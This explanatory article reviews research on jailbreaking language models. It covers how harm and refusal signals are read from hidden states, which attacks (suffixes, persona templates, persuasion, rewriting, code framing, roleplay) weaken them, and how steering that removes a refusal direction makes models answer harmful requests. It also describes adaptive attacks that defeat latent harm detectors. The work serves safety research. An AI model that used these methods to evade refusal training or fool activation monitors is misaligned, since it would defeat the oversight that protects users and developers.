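# Attacks that erase a language model's internal signal of harm

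## How a harm signal is read inside a language model

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. Developers train the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud, and users get past that training with jailbreaks, prompts that lead the model to answer anyway. Judging by its internal numbers, a jailbroken model often still seems to register the harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined three open chat models and found that the internal numbers for harmful requests the models answered were mostly closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for ordinary harmless ones.

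A model can comply with a request even when its internal state marks the request as harmful, and some attacks also remove that mark. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, a detector that reads a model's internal numbers blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts that had gone through an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defences in place. How useful the mark is depends on how researchers measure it, which takes only a little arithmetic.

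### What there is to read

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that is common in this research, has 32 layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream.

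The total for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The four models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have hidden states of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

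A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on conversations, including safety training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions and could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the base models' internal states. The later training mainly strengthened the link between this internal signal and refusal.

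Researchers usually count refusals by searching the model's replies for stock phrases, such as an apology. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found that this search counts some replies as answers when they hedge or decline in other words. Some of the jailbreaks reported as successful in this literature are therefore evasions.

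### From prompts to a score

The simplest way to read harm from hidden states is to subtract two averages. Run the model on a batch of harmful prompts, take the hidden state at the same layer and position each time, and average them. Do the same with harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is the difference-of-means direction:

*v* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The direction *v* points from the typical hidden state of a harmless prompt to that of a harmful one. A new prompt's score is the projection of its hidden state *h* onto *v*, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the length of *v*.

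score(*h*) = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and four prompts gave these:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | (7, 6) | 9.2 |
| Harmless C | (1, 3) | 2.6 |
| Harmless D | (3, 1) | 3.0 |

The harmful pair averages (6, 5) and the harmless pair (2, 2), so *v* is (4, 3). Dividing *v* by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6), which produces the scores in the last column. A fifth prompt with hidden state (6, 2) scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.0. The harmful prompts average 7.8 and the harmless ones 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3 and the new prompt falls on the harmful side. This score is a harm signal, a measure of how harmful a text is according to the model's hidden states.

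The score measures only a hidden state's position along the line. A hidden state of (−4, 10) therefore scores 2.8, the same as the harmless average, even though it is far from both harmless prompts.

Nothing in the arithmetic refers to harm, so the direction picks up whatever differs between the two batches of prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built such directions for 12 small models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, but first had to remove the closing punctuation from every prompt. The harmful prompts ended in full stops and the harmless ones mostly didn't, and this difference alone would have separated the two batches almost perfectly.

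The score also depends on the layer where it is read. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks a version of the score, ranging from −1 to 1, through the layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model. On harmless prompts, it stays around zero or fluctuates. On harmful prompts, it stays near zero for roughly the first eight layers, climbs through the middle layers, and ends at about 0.4 or higher, so a reading from layer 5 would miss nearly all of the rise.

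### Probes and AUC

A linear probe is a simple classifier that does the same job with trained weights. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until harmful examples tend to score above zero and harmless ones below. In the toy case, weights of (0.8, 0.6) and a constant of −5.3 would work. The fifth prompt would score 0.7, so the probe would classify it as harmful. A real probe's weights usually differ somewhat from the difference of means, because they depend more on the border between the groups than on their centres.

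The standard measure for either method is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The four toy prompts make four harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all of them, so the AUC is 1. Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-means directions average 0.975. Tsatsos got 0.878 to 0.931 on a harder set of prompts, in which the harmless ones deliberately contain alarming words.

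These high numbers overstate how well a probe would work as a detector, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. Subtracting 4 from every score in the toy table leaves the AUC at 1 but puts both harmful prompts below the 5.3 threshold, so a detector using that threshold would miss them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which nearly eliminated refusal, and then applied probes fitted before the attack. Across 72 measurements, the AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but in 49 of them the probe's original threshold classified no more than 60% of the prompts correctly.

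Detectors with similar AUCs can also perform very differently in use. Llorente-Saguer tried a second direction, optimised for ranking, which raised the average AUC from 0.975 to 0.982. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 71% to 80%. "The signal survives" can therefore mean that the ranking survives or that a detector still works, which is a much stronger claim.

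### Why position matters

Every token has its own hidden state, so a researcher must choose which one to read. Attention lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first hidden state that can reflect the whole request is the one at the last token of the user's instruction.

The instruction is followed by template tokens, fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. They are the same for every request and carry no content, but the model predicts the first word of its reply from the hidden state at the last marker. When Zhao and colleagues left the markers out, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, with smaller drops in the other two models. They read harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template, which is the starting point of the case for treating the two as separate signals. Mishra and colleagues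 found the same division in 15 models, where the reading at the end of the template followed each model's own decision to refuse and the reading at the end of the instruction was largely independent of it.

The two positions give different directions. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction read from the last template token with one pooled over all the tokens of the prompt, at the same layer. The two directions were about 73° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, which makes it hard to speak of a single harm direction.

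A low probe score at one token is weak evidence that the harm information has gone, because the signal may still be readable at another. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, ran probes on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak text and collected the ones that the probes missed at the final token. Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapping in 279 of these misses, across three models, and the same probe fired there in all 279. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt does not solve the problem, because it also flagged every harmless test prompt, which makes a high score at one token weak evidence of harm.

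All of these positions are in the prompt. A harmful prompt can receive a harmless answer, so detecting harm in the model's answer is a separate problem. The detector in *ForeSight* (2026) reads the hidden states after the first answer token and predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful, whatever the prompt was. In six models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Weng and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless prompts throughout the reasoning, but the tendency towards refusal words stayed weak until just before the visible answer began, when it rose sharply.

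### The single refusal direction

The idea of a separate harm signal grew out of a result about refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and template token. They then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on another set of prompts.

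Then they changed the hidden states directly, a technique known as steering. Removing a direction means subtracting a hidden state's projection onto it, which leaves nothing along that direction. In the toy example, (6, 2) becomes (1.2, −1.6), which scores zero. When they removed the direction at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered most of them. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

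This was strong evidence that the direction controls behaviour, since the intervention changed behaviour both ways in all 13 models. It was much less clear what the direction represents. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so subtracting harmless from harmful is nearly the same as subtracting answered from refused. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They also found that one jailbreak, a string of odd characters added to the request, lowered the reading to about the level of harmless prompts. That attack suppressed the model's harm signal if the direction represents harm, but it may have left the signal intact if the direction represents refusal. They tested only one string on one small model, so the result is weak evidence either way. Separating the two interpretations requires prompts on which harm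 and refusal don't coincide, which Zhao and colleagues later used.

Later work has weakened the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation and found several that work independently of one another, along with cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, and many of them differed substantially. Adding any of them still had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. A single direction can therefore be enough to control a behaviour without fully accounting for it, and the same caution applies to any direction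 labelled "harm".

### Two explanations for a signal that survives

Sometimes a harm reading falls because the direction has moved. Llorente-Saguer took a harm direction from the base version of Gemma-3, a Google model, and applied it to the chat version. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a direction fitted to the chat version itself caught 75.1%. The chat version still contained the information, but in a direction about 73° from the base version's.

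An attack suppresses a harm signal when it lowers one particular reading of harm, such as the score along one direction at one token. Erasure means that the harm information itself is gone, so no reading can recover it. Showing erasure therefore requires a much more demanding test.

There are two possible explanations for why the harm signal often survives a jailbreak. The first is that the signal reflects a robust judgement. On this view, the model has an internal state that tracks whether a request is harmful, safety training makes refusal depend on that state, and a jailbreak breaks that dependence. The state itself survives because it is closely tied to understanding the request. A model that no longer represented what made the request harmful would have difficulty producing the harmful answer.

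The other explanation is that attackers don't select ordinary jailbreaks for their effect on the harm signal. They look for one that gets an answer and stop once they find it, so the signal's survival doesn't show that it would withstand an attack aimed at it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies this reasoning to its own defence. Models trained with the help of harm probes kept their harmful output low under two standard attacks, but the paper does not call them secure, since neither attack took the probes into account.

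The two explanations make the same prediction for ordinary jailbreaks, but different predictions when an attacker targets the hidden states and the output together. If the model's judgement of harm is robust, either the harm signal should persist or the answer should stop being harmful as the signal disappears. If the judgement had just never been attacked before, the signal should drop while the answer stays harmful.

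## What happens to the harm signal under ordinary jailbreaks

Both explanations assume that the harm signal survives ordinary jailbreaks. Most of the evidence comes from studies that ran jailbreak prompts through open models and read the hidden states, and those studies disagree. One team found that the signal persisted under some attacks and dropped under others, while another found that it dropped under every successful jailbreak. Differences between the attacks explain part of the disagreement, but a surprising amount of it comes from which token's hidden state each team read.

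### Prompts on which harm and refusal come apart

Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused, using versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many of the answered harmful requests came from Sorry-Bench, a test set that includes some types of harmful request that models often answer without a jailbreak. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. For example, Llama 3 would not help a user who asked how to "sever" their employment with a company.

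The team started with the well-behaved prompts and averaged their hidden states to get two centres, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests. For each misbehaving prompt, they then checked which centre was closer. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At each layer, the comparison is

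*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, refused harmful centre) − cos(*h*, answered harmless centre)

A positive value means the prompt is grouped with the refused harmful requests. If the hidden states reflected only whether the model will refuse, a harmful request that the model answers should have a negative value.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the harm signal was positive on average, and harmless requests that the model refused grouped with other harmless requests. At the last template token, prompts grouped by whether the model refused them. This grouping started in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

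Zhao and colleagues also tested the tokens around these two, from just before the end of the instruction through the whole template. The last instruction token was the only position that separated prompts by harm in all three models, both for harmful prompts the models accepted and for harmless prompts they refused. Harm can therefore be read separately from refusal only within a narrow range of tokens, and a study that reads a few tokens later may be measuring something else.

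### A belief score for each prompt

To get one number per prompt, Zhao and colleagues averaged the comparison over all *L* layers:

Δ<sub>harm</sub> = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>*l*</sub> [cos(*h*<sub>*l*</sub>, *μ*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>harmful</sup>) − cos(*h*<sub>*l*</sub>, *μ*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>harmless</sup>)]

Here *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the hidden state at the last instruction token in layer *l*, and the two *μ*s are the centres of the two groups of prompts at that token. They call this the model's belief of harmfulness, although the formula measures only how much closer the hidden state is to one group than to the other. The same calculation at the last template token, with centres for refused and answered requests, gives a refusal score.

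The sign of the score can be misleading when the score is close to zero. In the earlier toy example, the centres were (6, 5) and (2, 2), and the fifth prompt's hidden state was (6, 2). Its cosines with the two centres are 0.93 and 0.89, so its score in that layer is 0.04, just on the harmful side. Harmless prompt D, at (3, 1), points in the same direction and gets the same score, even though the projection separated the two easily. Zhao and colleagues use zero as the cutoff but acknowledge that the right value may be different, because the real clusters probably overlap.

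They scored three kinds of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes are strings of odd characters like the one Arditi and colleagues tested. Templates are ready-made texts with a slot for the request, and they often give the model a role to play. Persuasion rewrites the request as a reasoned appeal.

Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high for some of the prompts. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harm score below zero, so those prompts looked harmless even at the token where harm is easiest to read. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that some jailbreaks leave the harm judgement in place, though their finding is usually repeated in a stronger form.

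### How often the score catches a successful jailbreak

The same paper turns the score into a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a prompt as harmful when Δ<sub>harm</sub> is above zero. The centres come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Every harmful prompt in the test had got past the model's refusal, so the detection rates measure how often the harm signal was still above zero when the jailbreak worked.

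| Harmful prompts that the model answered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| In a template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Rewritten by persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain, with no jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Suffixes hardly affect the detector. Templates don't affect it at all on the two Llama models, but nearly half of them get past it on Qwen2. A quarter of persuasion prompts get past it on Qwen2, and more than half do on Llama 2.

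The requests in the bottom row contain no attack, yet the score missed about four in ten of them on Llama 3 and Qwen2. Either those models had no internal signal of harm for these requests, which might be why they answered, or the detector's centres don't cover that sort of request. Either way, the jailbreak may not have caused some of the misses in the other rows.

Persuasion prompts also get past Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. It caught between 0% and 17.8% of them, far fewer than Latent Guard did. This may be because the rewriting softens the request, in which case a lower harm score is partly correct. Zhao and colleagues identify refusals by stock phrases, so a bland answer to a softened request could count as a successful jailbreak.

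A low score can also come from the detector's narrow training examples. On a moderation test set from OpenAI, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions of Latent Guard caught only 20% to 53% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding about 50 examples from the category raised this to between 83% and 96%. The hidden states evidently contained information that the original centres missed, although moving the centres this way might also cause the detector to flag more harmless text.

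Harm directions differ between categories, which helps explain the problem. On Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories. The refusal directions are much more alike, at 0.89.

### A drop under every successful jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested many more attacks. They used 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts, across seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the models, from the Vicuna, Qwen and MPT families, were easy to jailbreak. Most of the attacks rarely worked on the other three, which were Llama models.

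For each model, the team computed a difference-of-means direction from harmful prompts and harmless rewrites of them. To get the rewrites, the team told ChatGPT to change as few words as possible. The team then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states around the end of the prompt.

On Vicuna 13B, the cosine for a plain harmful request rose steeply towards the end of the instruction and tended to fall during the answer. Every successful type of jailbreak lowered the cosine at the end of the instruction, and the other models showed similar patterns. The drop was largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT 7B.

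Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak lowers the harm signal and how often it succeeds. If jailbreaks worked by lowering the signal, larger drops should go with higher success rates. The two jailbreaks with the largest drops both mix the harmful request with unrelated writing tasks, but on Vicuna 13B one succeeded 79% of the time and the other 33%. On Qwen1.5, a jailbreak that gives the model a villainous persona caused a fairly small drop and succeeded about 96% of the time. The averages include only successful attempts, so they can't show whether failed attempts at the same jailbreak lowered the signal less.

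A cosine can also fall while the projection onto the harm direction stays the same. The toy prompt at (6, 2) has a projection of 6.0 onto the harm direction and a cosine of 0.95 with it. If a jailbreak adds a lot of unrelated content and moves the hidden state to (0, 10), the projection is still 6.0, but the vector is longer, so the cosine falls to 0.6. Jailbreak prompts contain plenty of unrelated content, and the two that mix in other writing tasks produced the largest drops, so this kind of dilution could explain part of the result.

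Ball and colleagues also computed the average shift that each jailbreak causes in the hidden states, then subtracted it while the model processed jailbreak prompts that had previously worked. On Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100% to about 2%. When they removed the harm direction from the shift before subtracting it, the success rate only fell to 48%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to 66%. Most of the effect on that model therefore depended on the harm direction. On MPT 7B, removing the harm direction from the shift made almost no difference, so jailbreaks on that model seem to rely on something else.

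### Does the direction measure harm or refusal?

Zhao and colleagues object to studies of this kind and name an earlier version of this one. They argue that these studies read the hidden state at the end of the template, where it mainly reflects refusal, so a successful jailbreak would look harmless simply because the model is about to answer it.

Both papers describe a reading at the last token of the instruction, but they mean different tokens. Zhao and colleagues mean the last token of the user's own text. The preprint of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) explains that its token corresponds to the "end of instruction" tag, which is part of the template and comes after the user's text. The objection is therefore right about the position.

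Ball and colleagues showed that adding their direction makes models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would do the same, so this check doesn't settle what the direction represents. Because Arditi and colleagues had already linked the tag to refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. The reading still dropped, though by less in every model except MPT 7B. The harm signal itself could therefore have fallen.

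The choice of attacks also suggests that token position is the main cause of the conflict. Most of the 26 jailbreaks are templates or formatting tricks, and a few use suffixes. Zhao and colleagues found low refusal scores for suffixes and templates, but the harm scores often stayed high. The two studies share only one model, Llama 3 8B, so differences between models may also contribute. On balance, the drop is better evidence about refusal than about harm.

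### Harm that is still readable but overridden

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, also took their readings at the last token of the prompt, but their conclusion sounds like the opposite. They argue that models still recognise the harmful content in a jailbreak prompt and that a second signal overrides this recognition.

One study examined nine attacks on five models. The researchers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracted the hidden states in each pair, and found the single direction that best captured the differences. They called this direction the toxic concept. They then repeated the procedure with jailbreak prompts in place of the harmful ones. A third comparison, between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful prompts, gave a direction they called the jailbreak concept.

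To interpret a direction, the researchers ran it through the part of the model that converts hidden states into next-token scores and listed the highest-scoring words. On Mistral-7B, plain harmful prompts gave words such as "caution" and "warning". A suffix attack and a rewriting attack gave nearly the same list. For several attacks, the jailbreak concept gave "sure" or "yes", which is consistent with a compliance signal outweighing a harm signal.

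For other attacks, the words for the toxic concept are less clearly related to harm. Jailbreaks collected from social media gave "understood" and "received", encoded requests gave "decode", and one attack had "sure" at the top of its toxic list. Even "caution" and "disclaimer" might appear early in a guarded reply, and the model predicts the start of its reply at the last token. The lists may therefore show what the model is about to write as much as how it marks the request.

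Zhang and colleagues' detector is stronger evidence. They set its threshold for the toxic concept using plain harmful and harmless prompts, and it flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if it passes both that threshold and a second one for the jailbreak concept. Its average accuracy was 95%, so most of the jailbreak prompts must have passed the toxic threshold.

This is compatible with the drop that Ball and colleagues measured, because they compared jailbreak prompts with plain harmful requests, while the detector compares jailbreak prompts with harmless ones. In the toy example, harmful prompts score 7.8 on average and the detector's threshold is 5.3. A jailbreak that lowered a prompt's score from 7.8 to 6.0 would cause a clear drop, but the detector would still flag the prompt.

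A control experiment weakens the conclusion for two of the models. Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreak prompts and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one, which should have removed the toxic concept. The detector then found the concept in only 3% to 9% of the prompts on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna-7B, but in 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. In the latter two models, the detector responds largely to the text around the request, so its reading can't show that the model recognised the request itself.

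The evidence for overriding is also indirect. When the detector fired, the team strengthened the toxic direction and weakened the jailbreak direction, which cut the average jailbreak success rate from 61% to 2%. Each change alone cut it to 12% or 13%. But strengthening the harm signal would help whether another signal had overridden it or the jailbreak had weakened it.

### From the prompt to the answer

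In *HARC*, a July 2026 paper on a training method, Chua, Wu and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues recommend, then followed both into the model's answer. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

They needed new directions for the response side. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens, and then compared three kinds of answer:

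harm direction = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal direction = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

The models normally refuse plain harmful requests, so the researchers removed the refusal direction during the run to get the harmful answers. The second formula compares two kinds of answer to harmful requests, which keeps the difference between harmful and harmless topics out of the refusal direction.

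They tested one persona attack, one attack in which another model rewrites the request, and one that presents the request as a programming task. On Llama, successful attacks gave these readings:

| Attack | Harm in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Harm in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting | Below harmless prompts | High | High |
| Code framing | Like harmless prompts | Like harmless prompts | Moderate |

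The persona result matches what Zhao and colleagues found for templates, and the rewriting result resembles theirs for persuasion. Two teams, using different models and attacks, found that rewording a request can lower the harm reading at the end of the user's text. This drop is harder to dismiss than the one at the template, because refusal influences the reading much less at the end of the user's text. On Llama, the reading for rewritten requests was negative in nearly every layer, so the result doesn't depend on picking a particular layer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewriting makes a harmful request resemble educational or safety-related text.

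On Llama, the rewritten requests also had a high refusal reading at the end of the template, but the model answered them anyway, so a high reading there is evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

The results for Qwen are less clear. For the rewriting attack, the paper describes moderate to high levels of both harm and refusal at a single layer, but a negative harm reading across layers. Prompts framed as code looked like harmless ones on both models.

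Once the models started answering, their answers to the persona and rewriting attacks grouped with ordinary harmful answers on both models. Answers to the code-framing attack were separate from harmless answers but had a weaker harm signal than answers to the other two attacks. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even when it did not recognise the request as harmful.

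The model's hidden states could reflect only the subject of the answer, without any judgement that it is harmful, because by that point the model is processing harmful text it has already written. The plotted readings also come from the token where each group's signal peaked, so they show the signal at its strongest.

The signal in the answer may also not be the one that was missing from the prompt. On Qwen, at layer 27, the harm direction for answers is about 72° from the harm direction for prompts, but only about 46° from the refusal direction for answers. The signal that appears during a Qwen answer is therefore closer to refusal than to the earlier harm signal. On Llama, the harm and refusal directions for answers are further apart, at about 74°, so there is a stronger case that the harm signal is separate from refusal.

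### Which jailbreaks leave the signal intact

The harm signal at the end of the user's text usually survives adversarial suffixes, and on most of the models tested it also survives personas and other templates. Persuasion and rewriting often weaken it, and code framing leaves little of it. The claim that the signal stays intact under ordinary jailbreaks is therefore true only of certain attacks at certain tokens.

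The exceptions are some evidence against the idea that the model's judgement of harm is robust. Nobody chose the rewriting and code attacks for their effect on the harm signal, yet the signal was low in the prompt and the model still gave a harmful answer. The judgement could still be robust if the model makes it later, during the answer, or if the reworded request really is less obviously harmful. A later judgement is a weaker explanation for code framing, because the signal stays comparatively weak even after the harmful answer has begun.

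## Experiments that change the harm signal and watch the answer

When a probe detects harm in a model's hidden states, that information may affect whether the model refuses, or it may be an unused by-product of processing the request. Probe readings taken under ordinary jailbreaks can't distinguish these cases, because an unused signal could survive those jailbreaks even if it were fragile.

### A signal that nothing uses

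In the toy example, the harm score completely separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but changing such a score may not affect the model's answer. The score was 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second. Suppose refusal depends on a different sum in the later layers, −0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. Moving a hidden state from the harmless centre, (2, 2), to the harmful centre, (6, 5), raises the harm score from 2.8 to 7.8. The sum that controls refusal is 0.4 at both points, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

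Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its harm signal by using steering and replacement. In replacement, often called activation patching, they record the hidden states from one run and insert them at the same layer and position in another. If the output changes, something later in the model depends on what they changed.

A large enough change will disrupt a model whatever the change represents, so these experiments need controls, such as an equally large change in a random direction. Steering can also produce hidden states that no real prompt would produce. A successful result then shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it normally relies on that direction.

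### When "No" stops meaning refusal

Zhao and colleagues steered their three models with a harm direction, computed at the last token of the user's instruction, and a refusal direction, computed at the end of the template. They added one or the other to the models' activations on harmless requests, one layer at a time. On Llama 3, the harm direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100% of the time. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

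A refusal is ambiguous here because the harm direction might make the request look harmful, which leads the model to refuse, or it might only make the model more likely to produce the words that open a refusal. To separate these possibilities, the team designed a task called reply inversion, in which the two effects would produce different answers.

The researchers took a harmless request, such as a question about how to turn off the lights in a room, and asked the model to judge whether it could cause harm instead of answering it. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so "harmful" required an agreeable word and "harmless" required one that normally goes with refusing.

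Without steering, the model answered "No" to harmless requests. On Qwen2, the model used for the main results, adding the harm direction moved the answer towards "Certainly". If that direction only promoted refusal words, the answer should have stayed at "No". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly".

For harmful requests, the model answered "Certainly" without steering. Subtracting the harm direction changed this answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results were similar with other wordings of the question and on the other models.

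This rules out the simplest objection to the harm direction, that it is really a refusal direction. It is stronger evidence than the low cosine similarity between the two directions, because nearly perpendicular directions can still represent the same concept.

However, the task measures the model's stated verdict, which need not control how the model responds to the request. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harm direction caused much less refusal than the refusal direction did. Qwen2's verdict therefore changes with the harm direction, but its refusals depend on that direction less. Llama 3 provides the best support for the idea that safety training ties refusal to a judgement of harm.

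The task also does not distinguish a judgement of harm from the content behind that judgement. The harm direction presumably contains some information about weapons, fraud and the other topics of the harmful requests. A model that received this information along with a question about lights could reasonably answer "Certainly".

A further experiment on Qwen2 suggests that the effect depends on the category of harm. The team took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and subtracted harm directions computed from different categories of request. The direction from the same category turned the answer to "No" every time at the best layer, as did the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and the average of all the categories 52%. One average harm direction therefore captures only part of what the model uses when it answers.

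### What roleplay does between the request and the reply

If harm can be read at the request and refusal at the end of the template, something normally has to carry information from the request to the end of the template. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls this proposed link the safety relay and examines it in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

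They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard test sets, and wrote a harmless version of each that kept the topic, the grammar and the kind of output requested but dropped the harmful goal. They then put both versions into four roleplay wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario and task instructions. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without the wrappers, depending on the model and the test set, and between 0% and 10.4% with them.

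Both of the study's internal measures start from a contrast, the difference of means between the harmful requests and their harmless partners. If *r* is the contrast without roleplay and *d* is the contrast with it, the measure is

*ρ* = (*d* · *r*) / |*r*|²

*ρ* is 1 if roleplay doesn't change the contrast and 0 if the new contrast has no component along the original direction. In the toy example, *r* is (4, 3). If a wrapper changed the contrast to (3, 1), *ρ* would be (12 + 3) / 25, or 0.6. Chowdhury and colleagues call this number harmfulness retention when they compute it over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when they compute it over the template tokens that introduce the model's reply.

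The table gives both measures for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It covers requests that the model refused without roleplay, and separates those it stopped refusing with roleplay from those it still refused.

| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
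| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Retention is about the same whether or not the wrapper worked, and on Gemma it is higher for the requests that got through. The groups differ clearly only at the start of the reply. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where requests that got through had retention of 0.79 to 0.85 and transfer of 0.17 to 0.25. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, refused nothing under any wrapper, so there were no refused requests to compare.

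Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. On AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the reply shrank to 17–29% of its original length in the three models and changed direction. The contrast at the request kept at least 88% of its length.

High retention is partly a result of where the team took the reading, which makes it less impressive than it looks. A harmful request and its partner use different words with or without roleplay, so the hidden states of those words would differ in almost any context. The team also acknowledges that any part of the wrapper after the request can't affect the request's hidden states.

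On the Llama and Qwen models, the comparison changed the system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) as well as the roleplay. The plain requests came with a short system message, and the wrapped requests had none. Gemma had no system message in either condition and still showed the pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Putting refusal back

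The team then tested whether the weakened contrast affected refusal. While a model processed roleplay prompts that had bypassed refusal, they added back the missing part, *r* − *d*, at the tokens that introduce the reply. On Llama-3.1, the best settings restored refusal in 100% of cases for all four wrappers. On Qwen2.5 with AdvBench requests, the figure ranged from 71% to 100%. Results were much less consistent on Qwen3, where refusal rose by 99 percentage points for one wrapper and 0.2 for another.

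They also ran the opposite test, subtracting the contrast direction at the same tokens in plain requests. This stopped the models refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. The strongest results came from subtracting two to three times the projection, which reverses the reading instead of removing it. In the toy example, subtracting twice the projection would take the prompt at (6, 2) from a score of 6.0 to −6.0, far below the score of any harmless prompt. The result is therefore poor evidence about what happens when the signal is merely absent.

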